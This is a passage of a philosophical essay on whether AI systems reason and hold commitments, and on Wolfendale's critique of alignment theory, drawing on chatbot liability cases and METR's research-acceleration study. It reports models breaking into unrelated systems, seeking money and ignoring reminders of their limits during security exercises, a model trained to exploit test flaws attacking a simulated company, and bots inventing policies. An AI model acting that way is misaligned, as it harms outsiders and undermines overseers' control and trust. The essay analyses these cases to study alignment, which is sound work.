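Habit explains more of this behaviour than a stable goal does. The researchers replayed the incident with an added reminder of which systems were within the exercise. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. If the model cared only about winning, it would have had little reason to obey the reminder at all. Nor would it have had any reason to disregard the reminder three steps later if it cared about staying within the exercise.

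In another incident, an internal research model lost access to its practice system when that system shut down automatically. It looked for the system elsewhere, decided that the internet was an elaborate replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognized a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed its instructions to say that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty. It gave up within four steps in every replay that started when it found the practice system gone. This counts against a fixed desire to win, but not against a desire for a good score, since the instructions promised that giving up would not be penalized. Repeating the test with a penalty for giving up would help to distinguish between the two desires.

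Claude Opus 4.7 fits the role of a contestant best. It found a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and assumed that the organizers had included the company in the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behavior. But a notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it kept engaging with the company's site from 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Its behavior depended mainly on whether it had permission, the kind of consideration that the social theory emphasizes. But in replays without such a notice, it questioned whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

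In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to the practice system. It tried to quit eight times, but another configuration error prevented it from ending the session, and it eventually broke into someone else's system. A model with a final goal of completing the exercise would not have kept trying to leave. Its behaviour looks more like a habit of working while a session is open, combined with an assumption that whatever it found belonged to the exercise.

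Anthropic's training experiments also support the idea of a habit. The company built deliberately impossible training tasks and rewarded models only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these tasks scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Separately, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tests attacked a simulated outside company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. Behaviour learned from rewards for finishing a task by any means can evidently spread to new situations, although Anthropic did not find a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

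Later models did better but still had the problem. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 did so only when it said, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

### A goal for the length of a task

An agent that pursues whatever task people give it differs from a fixed-utility maximizer in how it treats the future. Suppose an archivist asks a model to sort a collection today and says she will ask it to mix everything up again tomorrow. A maximizer that valued ordered collections would have a reason to prevent this, perhaps by locking the archive, whereas a model that merely pursued its current task would sort the collection and stop.

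Rohin Shah's objection applies here too, since we could say that the second model maximizes a utility function that values carrying out the current instruction. A more definite claim is that it values completed instructions in general, in which case it should try to get people to give it more instructions, or easier ones. Anthropic found no sign of such a goal in the four incidents.

Some evidence suggests that models protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues presented models with descriptions of futures in which their preferences had reversed, and larger models showed a stronger preference against futures that reversed their strongest preferences. However, the models were choosing between written descriptions, and the researchers say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

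A temporary goal can still be dangerous. Mythos 5 looked for money and harmed outsiders while trying to complete an exercise that would have ended within hours. The argument for instrumental convergence requires only that an agent pursue a goal long enough for resources to be useful. The incidents therefore support this part of the alignment writers' case better than they support the idea of a fixed final goal.

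Opus 4.7 gave up its attack when an operator told it in a note that it had no permission. A reminder to Mythos 5 of the limits of its task lost more than half its effect within three steps. These results give only limited support to the motivation claim, which requires good reasons to have a lasting effect.

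## Whether a model can be held to what it says

When Ada took back her claim about the mushroom, Cora lost the right to repeat it. According to the participation claim, full intelligence requires this kind of standing. To find out whether a chatbot has it, we can ask who takes on a commitment when the chatbot makes a statement, who can challenge the statement, and what changes when someone withdraws it. Courts have had to answer these questions because customers act on what chatbots tell them.

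### The Air Canada case

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He applied in less than a week, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow retroactive claims. In February 2023 he sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still did not pay.

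Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and asked for $880, as Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports. Sookman (2024) explains in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

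The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. In February 2024 he awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

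Air Canada was in much the same position as the man who took the recruiting officer's shilling. It did not intend to offer Moffatt a refund, but it had put the chatbot on its website for customers to consult, and that was enough to make it answerable for the reply. Ada can take back her claim freely as long as nobody has eaten the mushroom, but Air Canada could not avoid responsibility by disowning the reply after Moffatt had relied on it to buy his ticket.

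According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the airline said it had built the chatbot before generative AI became available. The case was therefore not about a language model, though many people assumed it was. Rivers heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and he said it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

Sookman places the decision in a line of older cases about computers that followed fixed programs. In one, an American court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer does only what people have programmed it to do. Sookman similarly argues in a legal textbook that a program is a tool without a will of its own, so the intention behind its actions comes from the people who program and use it. This reasoning is less convincing for a language model, because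 nobody programs its individual answers.

### When a language model makes the statement

A German court has since reached a similar result without relying on anyone's intention. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a ruling of 9 June 2026 in which the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

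The company also has the final say on withdrawing a model's statement. In April 2025 a support bot named Sam told a customer of the coding company Cursor that each subscription covered only one device. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, the bot had invented this policy, and news of it spread online until Cursor co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed. An apology from Sam to the first customer would have settled little, because customers wanted to know which rules Cursor would apply to them.

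A chatbot's answer may create duties for a company even if the chatbot had no authority to make promises. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that an answer that does not change a contract can still mislead a customer who relied on it. The company may then have to find out whether other customers received the same answer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* adds that customers can reasonably rely on a chatbot that carries a company's branding and has been given an official role.

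The companies' liability in these cases does not show that a chatbot's statements are never its own. Heaton also cites the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who point out that Google would be equally liable if it had hired people to write the summaries. Those writers would still be making claims and would have standing of their own. An editor could ask them for their sources, and they could lose their jobs or their reputations.

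Unlike the writers, the chatbot has no money to pay Moffatt and no career to protect, so holding it responsible as well would achieve nothing. When companies argue over who should pay for a model's mistake, the model is not a party to the argument. Kirsten Thompson, a lawyer interviewed by National Magazine, compares such disputes to one in which an employer blames a staffing agency for sending a bad temp and the agency blames the employer for training the temp badly. But a human temp could give her own side of the story and look for another job.

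### Assertion, imitation and make-believe

Philosophers disagree about what a chatbot is doing when it produces a sentence that looks like a claim. One proposal is that it speaks on someone else's behalf, as a press officer does. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, rejects this because in a typical conversation nobody clearly takes responsibility for the content. The court cases weaken his objection for customer service chatbots, where the company is easy to identify. His objection is more convincing when a woman asks a general assistant whether to leave her husband, because the assistant's developer has no view on the matter.

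Williams and Bayne, whom Sambrotta cites, place chatbots somewhere between a tool and a full speaker, like a child learning to talk. Sambrotta replies that a child partly grasps the norms of inference, whereas a chatbot responds to statistical norms about which words occur together. He thinks users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the output as though a responsible agent had produced it. He calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts" because they look like assertions but nobody takes on the commitments an assertion normally carries. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann has also argued that language models cannot perform speech acts.

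Sambrotta defends *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, an article that denies that models understand language. It relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in a way that fits it. A planet's motion fits the law of gravity, but the planet cannot break that law or correct itself. The article holds that models fit the patterns of inference similarly, because their training gives them statistics about words and no sense that an inference is right or wrong.

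This describes pretraining better than it describes later training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a correct proof more likely even if people would seldom write such sentences, so it enforces correctness and not just what is usual. A model's verdicts on the labrador arguments depend on both validity and plausibility, which looks more like the partial grasp that Williams and Bayne describe than like following a completely different norm.

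Sambrotta has a better argument about status. When a child calls a lemon red, her parents treat her as having said something wrong and expect her to correct it. Developers can adjust a model's weights without treating the model as having claimed anything. But this difference is in what the parents and developers do, so a child and a model could respond to correction in exactly the same way and only the child would gain the status of a speaker.

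At the opposite extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They combine observations of what it does with assumptions about how mental capacities are connected. Someone arguing this way might infer from the fact that a system answers questions that it understands them, and then infer that it has beliefs. Brandom's followers would object to the last step, because on his account a belief is already a commitment that others can challenge.

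### Rumours and their sources

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, deny that a language model's statements can be meaningful even if nobody stands behind them. They argue that what an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and other attitudes, which models lack. Their argument implies that a chatbot's answer about fares means nothing, although Moffatt understood it well enough to act on it.

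Wolfendale disagrees in a post about critics of AI who follow John Searle, the philosopher who argued that a machine could manipulate symbols without understanding them. According to the summary in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, he accepts that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but he compares their output to rumours, which come from a diffuse social process. People can still interpret a rumour, question it and trace it back through the community that produced it.

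He also points out that people talk meaningfully about black holes and bowel cancer without having examined either, because they rely on experts. What a model says might get some of its content from the community in the same way. Wolfendale thinks the important difference is that people can be asked for their reasons and may change their views as a result. He therefore describes models as "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it". This description is more generous than his comparison with trained parrots, but neither treats models as full participants.

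The comparison with rumours explains how a sentence could have a meaning that no individual gave it, but it explains responsibility less well. Everyone who passes on a rumour is a speaker. If Cora repeats one about a neighbour, we can ask who told her and blame her for spreading it. In the Munich case, nobody had connected the publishers with scams before the model did, so tracing the summaries back to their sources would have led to people who had said something else.

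Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, offer a definition that fits this case. Let h be a person's situation when she asks a question, including what she already knows. P_human(h) is the set of conclusions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable material in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set of conclusions that a reader would draw from the model's answer. The answer contains no hallucination when

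P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

By this definition, a hallucination is an unsupported claim, whether or not it is false. If every reliable timetable wrongly lists a train at nine, a model that repeats the time is mistaken but not hallucinating. A model that invents a train at ten is hallucinating even if one happens to run. This closely resembles Brandom's distinction between being right and being entitled to a claim. Fenoglio also describes hallucinations as fluent text without entitlement rather than as failures of reasoning. However, the standard in the definition comes entirely from people. Floridi and his co-authors think that a model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and norms, and they advise against attributing any understanding to it.

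### Does a speaker have to be alive?

Some followers of Hegel think that no social arrangement could turn a language model into a reasoner, because only living things can be intelligent. In *Hegel against the machines*, Suther argues for this by contrasting a lion with a piece of iron. Iron rusts in damp air, but it isn't trying to do anything. The lion treats a gazelle as prey and hyenas as a danger because it is trying to stay alive and flourish as a lion, a purpose that no designer gave it. Things can be good or bad for the lion, and pleasure and pain are its most basic way of responding to them.

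Suther thinks reasoning is the human way of being an animal, not a separate faculty added to animal life, because people maintain themselves by shared norms that they can challenge and revise. Other animals cannot question the ends their species gives them. An AI system's objectives come from the people who build it. He concludes that nobody can create artificial intelligence without also creating artificial life. Richard Dien Winfield, another Hegelian, also thinks intelligence requires a living organism.

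The usual reply is that reasoning can run on any suitable substrate. A proof is equally valid whether someone works it out with neurons, with a pencil or on a silicon chip, and if understanding a word means mastering its inferential role, that definition doesn't require cells. Taking an inferentialist approach to language models, the philosopher Ryan Simonelli argues that a system could have conceptual understanding without sentience. On this view, a model could understand "pain" by knowing what follows from someone's being in pain, much as the blind biologist understands "tiger".

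This reply addresses a claim about materials, but Suther's claim is about purposes. He defines an organism by its organization, in which the parts exist for the sake of the whole and the whole maintains the parts. That definition does not require carbon, and his conclusion about artificial life seems to allow that a machine might satisfy it. Omohundro's chess robot would not, because it protects itself only to win more games, whereas the lion hunts to go on living. To refute Suther, a defender of machine reasoning would have to show that a system can have reasons of its own without having to maintain itself.

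The Air Canada case suggests one way to do this. The airline is neither alive nor sentient, but the tribunal treated it as having made a statement and made it pay for the mistake. So being alive cannot be a condition of having commitments in law. Suther could answer that the airline has this standing only through the living people who run it, own it and lose money when it pays. That is reasonable, but it requires life of the community as a whole, not of every member with standing. A model might then have commitments as a company does, through the people around it.

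### Keeping a commitment and taking it back

Even if people decide what standing a model has, they still need to know whether it could do what that standing requires. It would have to claim no more than it can support, remember what it has claimed, and withdraw a claim when faced with a good objection.

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tested whether the force of a model's wording matches the support for its claims. The study used 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bakhshi counted rhetorical devices and compared them with words and phrases that tie a claim to evidence or limit its scope, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". The gap between rhetoric and support was significantly larger in the models' texts than in either group of human texts. The models grouped things in threes almost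 twice as often as the experts did. They also used about twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without identifying a particular doubt.

Bakhshi explains the danger in Brandom's terms. A reader who accepts an overstated claim will use it as a premise, and the model will never have to answer for what follows. But his instructions may have caused part of the difference. He told the models to take a clear position and engage honestly with uncertainty, whereas the human authors wrote for magazines and websites before November 2022. He also measured how the texts were worded, not whether the models would defend or drop their claims if challenged.

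When Anthropic replayed the 2026 security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 obeyed a reminder of its limits much less often once a few steps had passed. This is some evidence about how long a constraint lasts, but it does not directly test promise-keeping, because the model had not promised to respect the limits.

Sambrotta notes that chatbots retract claims when users prompt them to. To judge how much a retraction matters, we have to compare how often a model retracts true claims with how often it retracts false ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. After every answer, a user asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason to doubt it.

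| | Right answers withdrawn | Wrong answers withdrawn | Share of withdrawn answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65% |
| Model B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 20% |

Both models correct the same number of errors. But a fifth of Model B's answers were wrong to begin with, and those it withdraws are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, so a withdrawal tells the user nothing. Model B is giving way to pressure, while Model A seems to be checking its answers. A fuller test would mix good and bad objections and repeat the questions later. A model that answers for its claims should withdraw those that face good objections, keep the rest and remember which ones it withdrew.

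Even when a user persuades Model A that a museum closes on Mondays, the correction changes only the text of that conversation, and the next user may get the old answer. Ada, by contrast, no longer makes her claim to anyone once she has taken it back.

### Stated reasons and real causes

Someone who challenges a claim usually wants the reason for it, and the answer is useful only if that reason helped produce the claim. Suppose a model that screens loan applications rejects a woman and gives her low income as the reason. She shows that it had the wrong figure and that her income is well above the minimum. If the stated reason was the real one, the model should now approve the loan. If it rejects her again and cites her short employment history, she has grounds to suspect that something else, perhaps her address, determined the outcome.

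Mythos 5 behaved somewhat like this in the security incidents, where it did not change its conduct despite evidence against its stated belief that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5.1's actions were more consistent with what it wrote about its surroundings, at least in the simulated version of the exercise.

Researchers studying introspection have tested more directly whether models can report what is happening inside them. Fenoglio describes experiments in which models trained to have a particular habit could describe it when asked. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and measured how this changed what the model reported about itself. He found a limited ability to detect such changes, but it was highly unreliable and depended on the context.

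Fenoglio argues that even perfect self-reports would not amount to commitments. A thermometer that accurately displayed its own faults would still not owe anybody an explanation. He is right that reports and commitments are different, but accurate reports would make a model much easier to hold to account. Some kinds of claim do not require such reports. A model that reads X-rays could earn trust through its record alone, as Brandom's chicken sexers do, but a model that rejects loan applications could not, because the applicant has a right to contest the reasons as well as the result.

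### What memory would change

It is hard to hold a model to a promise because it has no lasting memory and runs as many copies, but companies have solved a similar problem. An airline honours tickets sold by employees who have since left, because it keeps records and assigns someone to act on them. Air Canada's human staff took no part in Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot, and his screenshot provided the missing record. Copies of a model could similarly keep commitments that only one of them had made if they shared a list of promises.

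A record alone would not make the model answerable. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea concludes that an AI system can be made to answer for its failures only through a wider technical, human and institutional arrangement. Suppose a travel company runs a single agent for a year. The company keeps a public list of the agent's promises, sets aside a deposit to compensate customers the agent misleads, and suspends the agent if it breaks its promises too often. Customers could challenge the agent directly, and it could lose its right to make bookings. This arrangement would give the agent much of the position in a practice that Fenoglio requires.

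The deposit might still be only insurance for the company. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses from AI errors in May 2025, and such a policy can compensate a customer without affecting the model. The agent itself would be answerable only if the prospect of losing its standing affected what it does.

A decision theorist would say that the deposit then works as an incentive, and an experiment could test this. Suppose the agent has promised a hotel room to one customer, and another offers $50 more for it. An agent that cares only about profit will break the promise if the penalty is $20 and keep it if the penalty is $80. An agent that treats the promise as binding will keep it at either penalty, unless it has a reason that the first customer could accept, such as a fire at the hotel. Setting the penalty by contract does not determine which kind of agent the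 company has.

Models therefore lack standing partly because of how people treat them and partly because of what the models themselves are like. People could give today's systems public records, deposits and a complaints procedure without changing the models' weights. Whether a system would then keep its word when it would gain more by breaking it depends on what it has learned. If the participation claim is right, standing should also improve what a system can do. To test this, researchers could run the same model with and without such an arrangement, giving both versions the same information and equal practice. If the answerable version became no better at noticing its mistakes or revising its concepts, the claim would explain who counts as a member of the community without adding to our understanding of intelligence.

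## What the evidence does to the neorationalist critique of alignment

An agent that keeps its promises even when it would gain more by breaking them is close to what Wolfendale wants people to build. In his Aeon essay, "Geist in the machine", he argues that a better theory of agency than the alignment researchers' would lead people to build artificial persons, who could answer for their choices and hold others to account. His book *The Revenge of Reason* (2025) develops the theory of reason behind this argument. Urbanomic's page for the book lists prefaces by Brassier and by Negarestani, whose own *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) belongs to the same school.

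The critique has six premises:

1. Alignment researchers equate agency with utility maximization.
2. People's preferences are incomplete and change over time, and most of what people do optimizes nothing.
3. Human values look fragile, and power-seeking looks inevitable, only if we assume that agents maximize utility.
4. AI that improves itself need not cause an intelligence explosion, in which each system quickly builds a much better one.
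5. Alignment researchers have no account of self-determination, the ability to choose one's own aims.
6. People should aim to build artificial persons and treat them as equals.

### Are agents maximizers?

The first premise fairly describes the views of the field's founders. Omohundro expected self-modifying machines to become maximizers, and Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to look like maximizers. Wolfendale adds that Yudkowsky wants to formalize all reasoning with decision theory and Bayes's rule, a rule for updating the probabilities of hypotheses. Following the physicist David Deutsch, he objects that the rule cannot produce a new hypothesis. For example, Einstein had to think of general relativity before anyone could give it a probability.

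The premise does not describe the whole field today. Thornley, Grace and Shah all write about the risks of AI, and all have criticized the argument that capable agents must be maximizers. Carlsmith's hopes depend on an AI that obeys prohibitions. Even the orthogonality thesis does not need the premise. Yudkowsky states it as a claim about which agents can exist, and an agent could pursue paperclips without maximizing them.

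The second premise is well supported. The owner of the Fabergé egg has a gap in her preferences, and most people in the Allais experiments make choices that no utility function fits. In *The Revenge of Reason* (2026), a series of short pieces about his book, Wolfendale adds that choosing uses up attention. An ideal agent could consider every option without using up any attention, so extra options would never hurt it. But a woman who has to compare forty phone contracts may never get round to asking whether she wants to change careers. A decision theorist can include the effort of thinking in the calculation, but working out how long to think also takes thought, so at some point a real agent has to act without calculating.

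Current models seem to resemble people in this respect. Researchers can fit utilities to the models' choices, but models did not write better competition entries when winning would lead to an outcome they preferred. This is weak evidence about machines that developers might build later, and it does not settle whether an agent has to be a maximizer to be dangerous.

### Power-seeking without a utility function

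Suppose an agent that doesn't maximize anything has to move a company's records to a new server by Friday. It considers the authorized methods first and accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. If the best authorized method has an 80 per cent chance and using a stolen password has a 97 per cent chance, it will use the password. If it required only a 75 per cent chance, it would use the authorized method. An agent that doesn't maximize can therefore still seek power, depending on how demanding its task is.

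People are Wolfendale's own example of agents with many aims and no single utility function, and plenty of them seek power. Money and influence help with most projects, whether or not anyone is trying to maximize anything. Claude Mythos 5 looked for money during an exercise that would have ended within hours. Without needing to assume that AI agents are maximizers, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that those working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge.

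Values can be fragile even without a maximizer. A hospital might try a thousand budgets and keep the one that scores best on lives saved and days spent waiting. None of the staff wants to maximize anything, but the winning budget may leave out anaesthetic because the score doesn't count pain. Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, so it can also sacrifice things its score leaves out.

Wolfendale is right that power-seeking is not inevitable. A person can turn down a bribe on principle, and an AI might do the same. As Carlsmith argues, an AI's values can also be less exact if nobody asks it to reshape the whole future. However, alignment researchers need only show a serious chance of disaster to justify precautions, and the third premise does not eliminate that chance.

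### Is an intelligence explosion doubtful?

Wolfendale points out that people can already improve themselves and have not become gods. He expects self-improving machines to meet obstacles and trade-offs too. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

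METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but is very uncertain about that number.

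Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company would not be moving 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 24 weeks, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project still takes 13 weeks.

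METR's estimate has limits too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress even if AI didn't help invent it. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, although it thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now.

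Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster.

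Whether an explosion follows a doubling of research speed depends on how much progress each further doubling requires, so even a perfect measurement of that first doubling would not settle the question. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, and doubling it again requires as much progress as used to take two years. The next doubling will then take about a year. The table shows what happens after that under three assumptions. For simplicity, it treats the speed as constant until each doubling is complete.

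| Progress needed for each new doubling | Next doubling | The one after | The one after that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same every time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | Speed grows without limit within two years |
| Twice as much each time | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Speed doubles every year |
| Three times as much each time | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

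Wolfendale's obstacles and trade-offs would lead to something like the bottom row. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. What she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling is compatible with every row. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but is not confident, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

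Wolfendale is right that self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. But his comparison with people is weak, because AI has probably already done much to double the pace at which Anthropic improves its models, and nothing like this has happened in human self-improvement. The risk does not depend on an explosion either. In the middle row, research would be running at 16 times its old speed after three years, and courts and regulators would have to keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

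### Choosing one's own aims

Wolfendale thinks reasoning is essentially the power to revise. A scientist can revise any concept or assumption, and a free person can revise any desire or project. Wolfendale illustrates this with the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, who was used to being the cleverest person in the room until he struggled with a problem that another student solved immediately. Gorard realized that he was not the person he had taken himself to be. People had expected him to pursue pure mathematics, but he no longer had to, and could work on applied problems that interested him more.

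This kind of revision requires several motives that can conflict. If a single aim such as pleasure or survival decided everything else, nature or upbringing would have chosen that aim, and the person would not be choosing for herself. A paperclip maximizer therefore lacks autonomy, however intelligent it is. Wolfendale sees no reason a machine could not have autonomy, since he thinks the human mind is computational too.

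His claim that alignment researchers leave no room for AI persons is too strong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that some AI systems might have rights that alignment would violate, and might be owed some say in their own values. They cite earlier work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. But saying what developers would owe a self-determining system does not explain how a system could determine its own aims, so most of the fifth premise survives.

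Emergent misalignment shows why it would be useful to explain how changing goals for a reason differs from other changes of goal. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o recommend crimes without giving it any reason to approve of them, whereas Gorard changed direction because he had learned something about himself. The utility-maximizer picture treats both as mere changes of goal, which an agent has reason to resist. Wolfendale's account identifies the difference, but it does not specify what a developer would have to build for a model to change as Gorard did.

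### Newson on parrots and animals

In her review, *Artificial reason*, Georgie Newson summarizes Wolfendale's theory as the claim that language enables reason, reason enables norms, and norms enable autonomy. She therefore expects him to treat language models as rational, but she thinks he describes them as trained parrots.

He credits language models with more than that. In the deontologistics review Newson refers to, he applies the parrot comparison to image classifiers. He thinks language models absorb implication as well as connotation, so they have learned part of what he counts as meaning. He also places reasoning models on a path "from pre-cognitive to cognitive". He still does not regard models as full reasoners, so Newson is right about his conclusion, but she makes his view of them sound much more dismissive than it is.

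She also treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Oxygen makes fire possible, but a room full of oxygen isn't necessarily on fire. Language could similarly make reason possible even if some systems that produce language do not reason.

Newson then raises a harder problem for Wolfendale. If producing language does not show that a system reasons, something else about its design must determine whether it does, and she asks how he can be sure that animals lack this feature. He treats animals as clusters of instinctive drives, while she suggests that evolution may have produced many kinds of reasoner with different degrees of autonomy. Some researchers whose work he admires would attribute a little autonomy even to a slime mould moving towards sugar.

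This problem gets worse when he grants that a machine can move gradually from the pre-cognitive to the cognitive, because it is then hard to see why there must be a sharp line with every animal on the pre-cognitive side. He could reply that the machine makes this progress only by learning to separate implication from association in language, and that animals have no language. But newborn babies have no language either, so he would need to explain how they come to cross the line.

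### Capability without autonomy

Language models present the neorationalists with a dilemma. If models already reason in the social sense, that would support the view that intelligence grows out of shared reasons, but Wolfendale, who denies that today's models are autonomous, would have to accept that reasoning is not enough for autonomy. If models do not reason, then great capability requires neither reasoning nor autonomy, because models have proved VP ≠ VNP and broken into companies' networks. In both cases, very capable systems exist that do not choose their own aims, which is what alignment researchers fear.

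The evidence puts models somewhere between reasoning and not reasoning. They draw many material inferences, but associations distort some of them. A good reason can stop a model from carrying out a plan, but it has little lasting effect. The dilemma remains despite this uncertainty, because Wolfendale's denial of autonomy leads to the same result whether or not models reason.

His best reply is to separate intelligence from autonomy. In the Aeon essay, he defines creativity as the ability to invent rules and wisdom as the ability to use intelligence well, including by asking better questions. He expects machines to become creative and thinks they may eventually become wise, but he writes that neither entails autonomy. An autonomous being also has to ask whether its own aims are the right ones. On this view, capable models that lack autonomy don't count against his theory.

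The reply is consistent, but it concedes much of the orthogonality thesis by accepting that a creative and even wise machine might never question its aims. Wolfendale could no longer expect greater intelligence to free a machine from a foolish goal. The reply also fits awkwardly with his idea that science and self-determination depend on the same power of revision. If a model can revise a concept when an experiment goes wrong, he needs to explain why it would not also revise an aim when two aims conflict.

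He could avoid these drawbacks by arguing that a lack of autonomy limits how capable a system can become. Müller and Cannon (2021) offer support for such an argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the claim that AI will escape human control requires general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to ends. If so, the standard argument for existential risk is invalid, because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A system with general intelligence could presumably ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

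Anthropic's research provides a way to test whether instrumental intelligence has the kind of limit Wolfendale needs. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, for which instrumental intelligence is enough, and found that AI mostly assisted human researchers. McCandlish reads METR's report as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. There is such a limit if only systems that question their own aims ever make those contributions. If AI makes them while still pursuing whatever its developers assign, instrumental intelligence will have been enough. The mathematics of 2026 makes this second result more likely, because models produced new ideas in answer to questions that people had chosen.

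None of this shows that an AI's motives are random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses alignment writers of sliding from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that there is a substantial chance of it, and even that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated. Capability without autonomy makes unfriendly AI possible, and the security incidents are a reason to take the chance seriously. But a language model gets its skills and many of its motives from the same human text, so the two are related. A system without autonomy can also do great harm without a secret plan, by carrying out a careless instruction.

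### Would artificial persons be safer?

Wolfendale wants artificial persons for reasons beyond safety. He imagines people who get all their art from systems that satisfy their preferences but have no preferences themselves. These people would stop belonging to communities in which others challenge and deepen their tastes. People who let anonymous machines tell them what to believe or do would lose touch with experts they could hold to account. A perfectly obedient AI would not prevent either loss and might encourage both. He would rather people built artificial persons who are their equals, whom he compares to children.

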